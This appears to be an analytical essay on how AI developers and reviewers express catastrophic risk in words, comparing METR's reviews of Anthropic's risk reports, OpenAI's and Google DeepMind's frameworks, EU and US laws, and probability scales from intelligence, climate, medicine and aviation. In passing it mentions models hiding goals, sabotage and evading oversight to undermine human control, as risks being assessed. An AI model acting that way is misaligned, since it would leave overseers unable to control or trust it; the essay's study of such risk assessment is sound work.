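In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, which had raised the rating to "low". They called the review "relatively lightweight" because they had seen only the internal version of the report. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

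Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. But when a company can block an unfavorable review, a favorable one is weaker evidence than it would be if the reviewers had been free to publish either way.

METR had far more access for its next review, which covered the August section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were "low". METR also considered it "plausible" that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

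These two judgements are compatible because the capability threshold concerns how much AI speeds up research, not how likely a catastrophe is. A LessWrong commentary, *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), reports that Anthropic defined the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress" and concluded that its models had not reached it. A company that wants an early warning has to set the threshold where the risk may still be low.

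METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), helps explain its doubts. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. A threshold of two lies well inside that range, so the estimate alone could hardly support a firmer word than "plausible".

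The estimate and the threshold measure slightly different things. METR's data ran into October, but it judged the threshold against July's models, when progress may have been slower. But if AI was already helping with research before October 2025, the speedup over unassisted research would be greater than estimated. After reading the study and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

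Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on this study at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse.

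METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), uncutnews.ch's German translation of the study, METR added that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Greater access had made METR better informed but also meant that more of the evidence was secret. In October, Anthropic had removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen little beyond the report itself.

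Readers who cannot see the evidence have to consider how independent the reviewer is. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it access and credits for running their models. Mother Jones reported that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it needs the company's cooperation. In October the company began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but that access still depends on company policy.

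### Agreement on a word and agreement on a probability

Suppose Anthropic's staff privately put the risk from Opus 4.6 at 1 in 100,000 and METR's reviewers put it at 1 in 1,000. Both could sincerely call the risk "very low but not negligible", and METR would mark the claim "agree". Their estimates of expected harm would differ a hundredfold, and they might want very different safeguards, but readers couldn't tell this from the rating or from METR's "agree".

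Two people who both put a risk at 1 in 5,000 may appear to disagree because one calls it "low" and the other "very low". Anyone comparing METR's reviews from different years could likewise mistake a difference in wording for a change in the risk.

METR's agreement suggests that it did not consider a catastrophe very likely, since a reviewer who put the chance at 1 in 5 would presumably not have called the risk "very low". The agreement is much weaker evidence for distinguishing an estimate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. METR was also responding to a phrase that Anthropic had already chosen, and it is easier to accept a vague phrase than to arrive at the same one independently. METR could have tested the agreement better by writing down its own estimate before seeing Anthropic's rating.

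The best argument for these reviews is that they test the evidence and reasoning, which matter more than the final rating. If Anthropic had published only "1 in 20,000", nobody could have told from that figure that the company had miscounted a survey answer or that its concealment tests had problems. Review can also improve a report before publication. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of METR's complaints. Readers who distrust METR's overall verdict can still use its separate marks to see which parts of the argument it found weak.

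This is a good reason to have outside reviewers, but not a reason to omit a range from the rating. METR could check the same evidence and also state the highest probability it would call "very low". Without such a limit, it is unclear how serious a flaw must be before a reviewer should reject the rating. In 2025, METR marked a flaw "critical" only if it was severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion. A flaw that raised the risk tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, might not qualify, because both probabilities can be described as "very low".

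METR's dispute with Anthropic over the early warning threshold was easier to interpret because Anthropic had set the threshold at a doubling. METR could compare its own estimate with that figure and report that the models might already have crossed it.

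## How other developers, regulators and safety fields define risk words

The best-known labels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic's early warning threshold, are capability thresholds rather than probabilities. OpenAI's "Critical" describes a model's abilities before any safeguards, while Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains after them, so the same model could deserve both labels, even though "Critical" sounds far more alarming.

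### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangerous AI abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches "High" when its abilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" when they present "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector". The framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but gives no figure for a "meaningful" risk.

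OpenAI's detailed definitions are almost entirely about a model's abilities. A model is High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer would. One definition of Critical self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model could meet the biology definition while posing almost no risk, for example if it ran on a disconnected computer with no users.

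Converting a threshold into a probability of harm requires several more estimates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, a 10% chance that someone would use such a model to attempt a catastrophic attack within a year, and a 2% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop the attempt. The chance that such an attack gets past the safeguards is then 1 in 1,000. If the safeguards failed only 0.02% of the time, the chance would fall to 1 in 100,000, but the model would still be Critical.

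OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows that a model's risk label and its actual risk can change independently. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in the model. A model meets that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a single high-level goal.

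"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence for an ability. It would be true whether OpenAI put the chance that Astra had crossed the threshold at 5% or 95%. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal obligations, states that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The company also treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better tools or prompting might bring out more. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that a model can be handled as Critical either because OpenAI has demonstrated the ability or because it could not rule the ability out.

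By September OpenAI had stronger evidence, because Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold and judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. It released Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

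Astra was rated Critical and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High, but this does not establish that Astra posed more risk once OpenAI's safeguards were in place. In tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra answered 8.5% of requests and Sol answered 41%. If nothing else differed, each request Astra answered would have to be nearly five times as dangerous as each one Sol answered for the two models to pose the same risk. That may well be the case, given how much more capable Astra is, but nobody can work it out from the two ratings.

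OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" is the closest counterpart to Anthropic's rating because it is also a verdict on residual risk. The verdict is pass or fail, so readers learn that OpenAI considers the risk small enough to release the model, but not how small. Anthropic's "very low" gives a vague indication of size without settling whether the risk is acceptable.

OpenAI is revising this system. Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, called for halting further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in some training and promised to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the change as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates back to 2023. OpenAI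 was still using the categories in November, when it rated another model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety cases and a review, before each stage of development, of whether the company's combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access".

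### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. Google also added "tracked capability levels" for significant but not severe harm. The framework's glossary has no casualty or damage figure for "severe" or "significant".

Some of Google's levels describe only ability. For example, a model reaches one level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Other levels also refer to harm. A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it can give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on a probability, but Google does not state one, so the same expected harm could mean a 1 in 10 chance of 1,000 deaths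 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths.

Google's framework also uses "cannot rule out", but as part of a definition. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further measures, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". A model might therefore reach this level partly because Google's tests had become less informative.

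Google automatically treats a model that reaches none of the levels as an acceptable risk, reasoning that it lacks the abilities to contribute much to serious harm. For other models, Google has to judge whether safeguards have reduced the residual risk to "an acceptable level". It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and how often related incidents have happened. For misuse, it also considers whether other public models are equally capable and less protected, in which case it expects its own model to add little risk. Google does not say what probability would be acceptable, and acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

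Google's framework relies on a verbal probability at one point. Google may accept the risk from a model at the stealth level if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would create a material risk of significant harm, but the framework doesn't define "very unlikely".

### What the law asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that follow its chapter on safety and security estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They may use a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The estimate may be quantitative, qualitative or something in between, so both "very low" and "0.01% to 0.1%" are permitted. The code's examples include a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that pairs an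 "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a matrix of probability ranges in percent and damage ranges in euros.

The Code also calls for developers to set risk tiers and use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and defined by the model's capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional, and developers may use other criteria when tiers do not suit a risk. Capability thresholds are therefore the standard way to comply, even though the same chapter calls for probabilities.

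In its governance document, OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its published tiers describe what a model can do. Tier 3, the highest for cyberattacks, has almost the same wording as "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework. Once OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the model had presumably reached the top of the May scale, and the company would have needed a fourth tier because the Code requires one that has not yet been reached.

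California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, sets numerical thresholds for severity. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with its most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

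Neither "foreseeable" nor "material" specifies a probability. A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person could anticipate it, and most of the pathways in Anthropic's reports would qualify because the company has described them in print. "Material" means roughly "large enough to matter", which, like "negligible", depends on how severe the harm would be. The law sets a minimum severity but no maximum, so the same phrase applies to both an accident that injures 51 people and human extinction. A 1 in 10,000 chance might reasonably count as immaterial for the accident but material for extinction.

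Even the numbers in a legal definition can change when a company paraphrases it. OpenAI's governance document refers to "greater than 50 fatalities", whereas California's law also counts serious injuries. An incident that killed 10 people and seriously injured 100 would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's version of it, though OpenAI gives the figure as part of a broader definition and may not intend to exclude such a case. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for "severe harm", at hundreds of billions of dollars instead of one billion. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

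The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with the governor then replaced much of this text with terms close to California's. "Unreasonable" has no fixed probability. In negligence law, whether a risk is reasonable depends partly on how hard it would be to avoid, so a small risk that is easy to remove may be unreasonable even when a larger one that nobody could reduce is not.

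| Document | Figure for severity | Wording for likelihood or acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Risk "sufficiently" minimized |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | None | "Acceptable level" |
| EU Code of Practice | None | Estimate of probability required, but words are enough |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" |
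| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | "Unreasonable" |

Lawmakers find severity easier to quantify than probability because a court can count the dead and injured after an incident but cannot observe how likely the incident was beforehand.

### Published scales for risk words

Other fields have published scales that match words to numbers. The next table shows five general-purpose scales, which their users apply to many unrelated questions. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysts across the US intelligence agencies, and British analysts use the probability yardstick. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN's body for assessing climate science. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in the food chain, and the National Risk Register is the British government's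 public list of possible emergencies.

| Scale | Classes, from least to most likely |
|---|---|
| US Directive 203 (2015) | Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5%; very unlikely: 5–20%; unlikely: 20–45%; roughly even chance: 45–55%; likely: 55–80%; very likely: 80–95%; almost certain: 95–99% |
| UK probability yardstick | Remote chance: up to 5%; highly unlikely: 10–20%; unlikely: 25–35%; realistic possibility: 40–50%; likely: 55–75%; highly likely: 80–90%; almost certain: 95% or more |
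| IPCC guidance (2010) | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1%; very unlikely: 0–10%; unlikely: 0–33%; about as likely as not: 33–66%; likely: 66–100%; very likely: 90–100%; virtually certain: 99–100% |
| EFSA guidance (2018) | Almost impossible: 0–1%; extremely unlikely: 1–5%; very unlikely: 5–10%; unlikely: 10–33%; about as likely as not: 33–66%; likely: 66–90%; very likely: 90–95%; extremely likely: 95–99%; almost certain: 99–100% |
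| UK National Risk Register (2023) | Class 1: below 0.2%; class 2: 0.2–1%; class 3: 1–5%; class 4: 5–25%; class 5: above 25% |

The same words have different ranges on different scales. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the US intelligence scale but only "unlikely" on the European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA's). A 2% chance is "remote" on both intelligence scales and "extremely unlikely" on EFSA's, but it falls in the middle of the National Risk Register's five classes. The register covers only serious emergencies, for which 2% is not especially low.

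The scales also divide up probabilities differently. The IPCC's classes overlap, so an event with a probability of 0.5% is all of "exceptionally unlikely", "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British yardstick has gaps between classes, so an analyst who puts an event's probability at 7% has to round up or down. Directive 203 has no class below 1%, so read literally, it has no term for a 1 in 10,000 chance.

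Only the National Risk Register has a standard time period. It rates the chance of a reasonable worst case over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for malicious attacks. A 1% rating therefore means about 0.2% a year for an accident or natural hazard and about 0.5% a year for an attack, so two risks in the same class can have quite different annual probabilities.

None of these scales defines "very low" as a probability. The IPCC uses the phrase for confidence, which it grades separately from likelihood, on a scale from "very low" to "very high", according to the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. Directive 203 is stricter and forbids analysts from combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Anthropic's February rating for novel weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", would break that rule.

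"Very unlikely" appears in three of the scales, and Anthropic used it in August for the presence of severe and pervasive misalignment. It means a probability of 5% to 20% on the American scale and 5% to 10% on EFSA's. Anthropic may have meant something far smaller, or it may have meant something like 5%, since the claim was only one step in its argument. The final estimate changes by a large factor depending on which it meant, so a reader cannot safely use another field's scale to interpret the phrase.

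The more serious limitation is that the scales don't distinguish between very low probabilities. The lowest class has an upper limit of 5% on the two intelligence scales, 1% for the IPCC and EFSA, and 0.2% in the National Risk Register. British intelligence analysts would use "remote chance" for both 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. The register separates those two, but it puts 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million in the same class. Kent's table had the same limitation in 1964. Adopting any of these scales would leave most of the uncertainty about "very low but not negligible" unresolved.

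The scales suit the questions their users usually face. A minister who asks whether one country will invade another mainly needs to know whether to expect it, and in most cases would act the same way at 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 100,000, so classes 10 or 20 percentage points wide are precise enough. For a catastrophe, ratios matter more than percentage points. A 1 in 100 risk is 10,000 times as large as a 1 in a million risk, but the two are less than one percentage point apart.

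### How medicine and aviation define smaller probabilities

Medicine and aviation have words for much smaller probabilities. The left column of the next table comes from the European Commission's 2009 guideline on how manufacturers should describe side effects, and the right column from AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on the safety of systems in large aircraft.

| Side effects, per patient treated | Aircraft failures, average per flight hour |
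|---|---|
| Very rare: below 1 in 10,000 | Extremely improbable: 1 in a billion or less |
| Rare: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Extremely remote: 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million |
| Uncommon: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Remote: 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Common: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Probable: above 1 in 100,000 |
| Very common: 1 in 10 or more | |

Each medical class between the two extremes spans a factor of ten, and each middle aviation class spans a factor of a hundred, so both scales put 1 in 100 and 1 in a million in different classes. The same word can mean different probabilities in different fields. "Remote" means at most 1 in 100,000 per flight hour in aviation, but 1% to 5% in an American intelligence report.

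These figures are rates for a single exposure, meaning one patient or one hour of flight, and the total risk can be much larger. If 50 million people take a medicine with a side effect that affects 1 in 20,000, about 2,500 of them will suffer it, even though it is classed as "very rare". Similarly, a fleet of 1,000 planes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours in all. A failure with a probability of 1 in a billion per hour would then have about a 9% chance of happening at least once. Aviation engineers call such a failure "extremely improbable", but the IPCC's term for its probability over the life of the fleet would be only "very unlikely". An AI developer that borrowed the aviation term would have to decide whether it applied to one conversation, one year of deployment, or everything a model ever does.

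Regulators could define classes with such low probabilities because they had accident records covering many flight hours. European aviation authorities began with the historical rate of serious accidents from operational and airframe causes, which was about one per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, so the authorities wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowed rate among them, which gives each failure a limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour. "Catastrophic" here usually means the loss of a single aircraft with several deaths, a much smaller harm than most discussions of AI catastrophe are about.

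In medicine the data come from clinical trials and from reports after a drug goes on sale. The European guideline also covers side effects that doctors have reported but that no trial has recorded. If none of 3,600 trial patients had the side effect, the manufacturer divides 3 by 3,600, which gives 1 in 1,200 as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The label is based on that upper end, so the manufacturer has to call the side effect "rare" and not "very rare". To use "very rare", it would need more than 30,000 patients without a case. When the data do not support any estimate, the manufacturer uses the category "not known".

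No airline has flown one design for long enough to observe a rate of 1 in a billion, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. But if the systems are not fully independent, and 1 in 100 failures of one also disables the other, through a shared power supply for example, the chance rises to about 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times the limit. Under the guidance, engineers should therefore look for shared causes, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is.

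Aviation regulators make an exception for software and do not ask manufacturers for the probability that it contains a dangerous design error. Parts can wear out at a measurable rate, but faulty code fails every time the wrong conditions occur, and nobody can reliably estimate how many such faults remain. Regulators instead require stricter development and testing procedures for software whose failure would do more harm. A hidden goal in an AI model is more like a design error than a worn part, so even engineers in aviation, the field with the most exact vocabulary for rare disasters, would probably not assign it a probability.

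An AI developer can define its risk words without failure data. It could decide, for example, that "very low" means a chance below 1 in 10,000 per model per year. Data matter when the developer has to place a particular risk on that scale. A company that couldn't tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million could give a range that spans several classes, or write "not known", as drug manufacturers do.

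## What readers take the words to mean

A developer that published a scale matching words to numbers would still depend on readers to use it. Psychologists have tested whether readers use the scales of climate scientists, intelligence agencies and drug regulators. Readers often ignore a scale that appears elsewhere in a document, and they tend to interpret the words for the lowest probabilities as much higher numbers than the writers meant. Printing the numerical range next to the word helps a good deal, but many readers still give estimates outside it.

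### Words with an official range

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students. Each read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence. One group saw only the words, a second could also open the IPCC's table of ranges at any time, and two more saw a numerical range next to the word in every sentence.

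The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%. Among people who saw only the words, fewer than 5% gave a range wholly below that limit, and about half gave one wholly above it. Access to the table barely changed these figures. In the two groups without printed ranges, the median best estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". Nearly two-thirds of these readers also put at least some of the words in the wrong order. Readers may therefore miss the change when a developer signals a higher risk by moving from "very low" to "low".

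The wording of the sentences may explain some of this. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences was a double negative, stating that heat waves and similar extremes were very unlikely not to become more frequent. A reader who lost track of the negatives and answered 95% for that sentence, but 5% for the other two, would average 35%. Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word, so the double negative is probably not the whole explanation, but it is a reason not to take the 33% too literally.

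When the sentence included a numerical range, readers' median estimate for "very unlikely" fell to 17%. Across all the words, the share of best estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%. When the printed range spanned only 5 percentage points, readers' own ranges for "very unlikely" were typically 12 points wide, compared with 20 for readers who saw the IPCC's full range. A developer could therefore show its own uncertainty through the width of a printed range, which it cannot do with a single word.

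These volunteers all came from one American university community, but the pattern holds far more widely. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a 2014 study by Budescu and colleagues with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people read the IPCC's words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word made the readings more alike across languages and raised the average rate of agreement with the IPCC's ranges from 27% to 40%, though most answers were still outside those ranges.

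*Lost in translation?* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations departed much further from the IPCC's ranges and varied more. Readers of a translated risk report may therefore be further from its intended meaning than readers of the original.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tried the same remedy with Directive 203, the American intelligence standard. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and showed each person eight statements from US intelligence reports. They mainly measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the standard defined it as 5% to 20%, the ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of 53%.

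Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this measure penalizes readers for being precise. If a reader takes "likely" to mean 60% to 75%, that range is entirely inside the official 55% to 80%, but the reader's agreement score is only 60%. They reanalyzed the same data using the share of each reader's range that lay inside the official one.

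| How readers could see the official range | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, revised measure | Best estimates inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the word | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Every score is higher on the revised measure, but brackets still score well above the other formats. The table and the pop-up did poorly largely because people did not use them. Only 47% of those with a link to the table ever opened it, and they did so for about two of the eight statements. In the 2014 climate study, readers clicked on the table only one time in eight. Those participants knew that the researchers were asking what the words meant, so an ordinary reader of a 200-page risk report is probably even less likely to turn back to a page of definitions. EFSA's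 *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* similarly concludes from the research that words alone cause significant misunderstanding and that making a table available helps only slightly.

Readers did much better with the intelligence scale than with the climate scale, even without help, perhaps partly because the IPCC's ranges overlap. The way a range is printed may matter too. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers strayed less toward 50% when they saw "0–33%" than "<33%". A developer that wants to define "very low" should probably print both ends of the range, as in "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000", rather than only an upper limit.

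Another remedy is to change the official ranges to match how people already use the words. Budescu recommends this for the IPCC, whose range for "very unlikely" is much narrower and more extreme than the public's. When he and his colleagues derived new ranges from American answers and tested them on British and Australian ones, agreement was about 40%, versus 26% for the official ranges. This would not suit a catastrophe scale, because the public does not seem to have a common word for 1 in 10,000, so a developer would have to give some word a new meaning.

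Trained readers may do little better than lay ones. According to Wintle and colleagues, the interpretations of weather forecasters trained to attach particular numbers to particular phrases varied just as much with context as other people's did. In an earlier experiment, a small group of intelligence analysts used the words in ways that did not match their organizations' scales. This is some reason to expect similar problems among regulators and safety researchers, although the large experiments used members of the public.

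### Probabilities below 1 percent

Participants in the intelligence experiment answered on a slider marked in whole numbers from 0 to 100, so someone who thought a phrase meant 1 in 10,000 had to answer 0% or 1%. In the main part of that experiment and in the 2009 climate study, no phrase had an official range entirely below 1%. These experiments can therefore show that a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 33%, but not that a reader takes "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 when the writer meant 1 in a million.

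The best evidence on smaller probabilities comes from medicine, where "rare" officially means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. Many health communicators use words because they worry that patients will not understand numbers (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*). *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomized trials in which people read a short drug leaflet that described the chance of side effects in either words or numbers. On average, people who read "rare" gave estimates about 10 percentage points higher than people who read the equivalent number. For "common", the difference was about 35 points. Two British research groups ran all ten trials between them. The review pools results for four of the five official labels, but not for "very rare".

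In a trial with 120 patients who took statins, the average estimate for a "rare" side effect was 18.0%, according to *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026). That is 180 times the upper limit of the official range. Patients who saw the number instead of the word gave an average of 2.1%, which is still at least 21 times too high. In the trials that Büchter and colleagues reviewed, only 9% to 50% of the people who saw a number repeated it correctly. Some may have found the numbers hard to use, and others may have thought their own risk was above average.

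Averages exaggerate the typical reader's mistake when the true probability is tiny, because an answer can be much too high but only slightly too low. Suppose 90 of 100 readers correctly answer 0.1% and the other ten answer 50%, perhaps because they have no idea. The average is then about 5%. Such answers could partly explain the 18.0%. The ten mistaken readers still matter to a developer, however, since one of them could be a legislator.

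People also seem to match words to numbers differently when they choose a word for a number than when they read the word. *Risk communication in clinical trials* describes an experiment in which participants chose the best label for a given frequency. For 1 in 20,000, 42% chose "very rare", the European guideline's label. But for 1 in 4,000, which is officially "rare", only 24% chose that word and 34% chose "uncommon". If people reserve "rare" for frequencies below 1 in 4,000, they should think of a smaller frequency when they read it, but the leaflet trials found that they thought of a far larger one. A developer that asks its staff which word best fits 1 in 10,000 will therefore not learn what number the public will take from that word.

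Adam Harris and Adam Corner reported in 2011 that people also gave the same phrase a higher probability when it described a more severe outcome. Severe events tend to be rarer, and readers adjust for how often they think an event happens, so the effect of severity is hard to isolate. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton had examined both influences in 1990, and Harris and Corner designed their scenarios to hold frequency constant. On this evidence, a "very low" risk of catastrophe would sound more probable than a "very low" risk of rain.

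Other work suggests that severity could lead readers to underestimate the probability instead. Budescu and colleagues mention a 2003 experiment in which Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag found that writers and readers interpreted probability words differently and that the interpretations depended on how severe the event was. Patt and Schrag speculated that the public might therefore underestimate the probabilities in climate reports. This could happen if writers chose stronger words for worse events and readers discounted them as exaggeration. It is hard to tell which effect would be larger for AI, where readers disagree about both how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

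How readers interpret "unlikely" also depends on the range of outcomes they have in mind. In experiments from 2013, Karl Halvor Teigen and colleagues showed people how a set of outcomes was distributed, such as how long a number of laptop batteries had lasted, and asked them to name an "unlikely" result. People mostly chose extreme values that had never occurred in the set, even though they usually put "unlikely" at 10% to 30% when asked for a number. A reader of "catastrophe is very unlikely" might similarly picture the most extreme catastrophe, such as human extinction, when the writer meant to include much smaller disasters. The reader would then infer a lower probability of a worse event than the writer meant. More careful wording of the probability would not correct this, so the writer would have to state how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

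### "Very low" and "not negligible"

Scales treat a risk word as the name of a level, and *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* observes that most discussions of such words do the same. Teigen and his colleague Wibecke Brun drew attention to a second property, which they called direction. Some phrases make people think of reasons why an event might happen, and others of reasons why it might not, even when both stand for the same probability. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read either that a medical treatment had "some possibility" of working or that its effect was "quite uncertain". Nearly three times as many people endorsed the treatment when they read the first phrase, although a separate group gave both phrases the same numerical probabilities.

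In "very low but not negligible", "very low" suggests reasons why the catastrophe will not happen, such as a model's limited abilities and the company's monitoring, while "not negligible" suggests reasons why it might. In English, the clause after "but" usually carries the main point, so Anthropic's order mildly calls attention to the risk. The reverse order, "not negligible but very low", would describe the same probability but sound reassuring. Where Anthropic expressed the same judgement as only "very low", as in its conclusion on sabotage by Opus 4.6, it left out the half that suggests a reason for concern.

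The word "not" can reverse a phrase's direction. People who hear "it is not quite certain that I will succeed" think of failure, although "certain" alone suggests success. Similarly, readers take "not negligible" to mean that they should not stop worrying, although "negligible" alone suggests that they can. The effect of "not" on the probability readers infer is harder to predict. On the IPCC scale, "not unlikely" would literally cover everything from 33% to 100%, but in conversation it usually means something weaker than "likely". "Not negligible" likewise excludes only the bottom of the scale. In Anthropic's phrase, "very low" sets the upper limit, so the whole phrase describes a range without a number at either end.

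Readers agree less about what negative words mean than about positive ones. In the intelligence experiment, the standard deviation of the best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Michael Smithson, Budescu and others also found less agreement on negative wording. These results concern words with a negative prefix. A negated negative such as "not unlikely" could be even harder to interpret, since the reader has to work through two negatives, but Wintle and colleagues did not test any such phrases.

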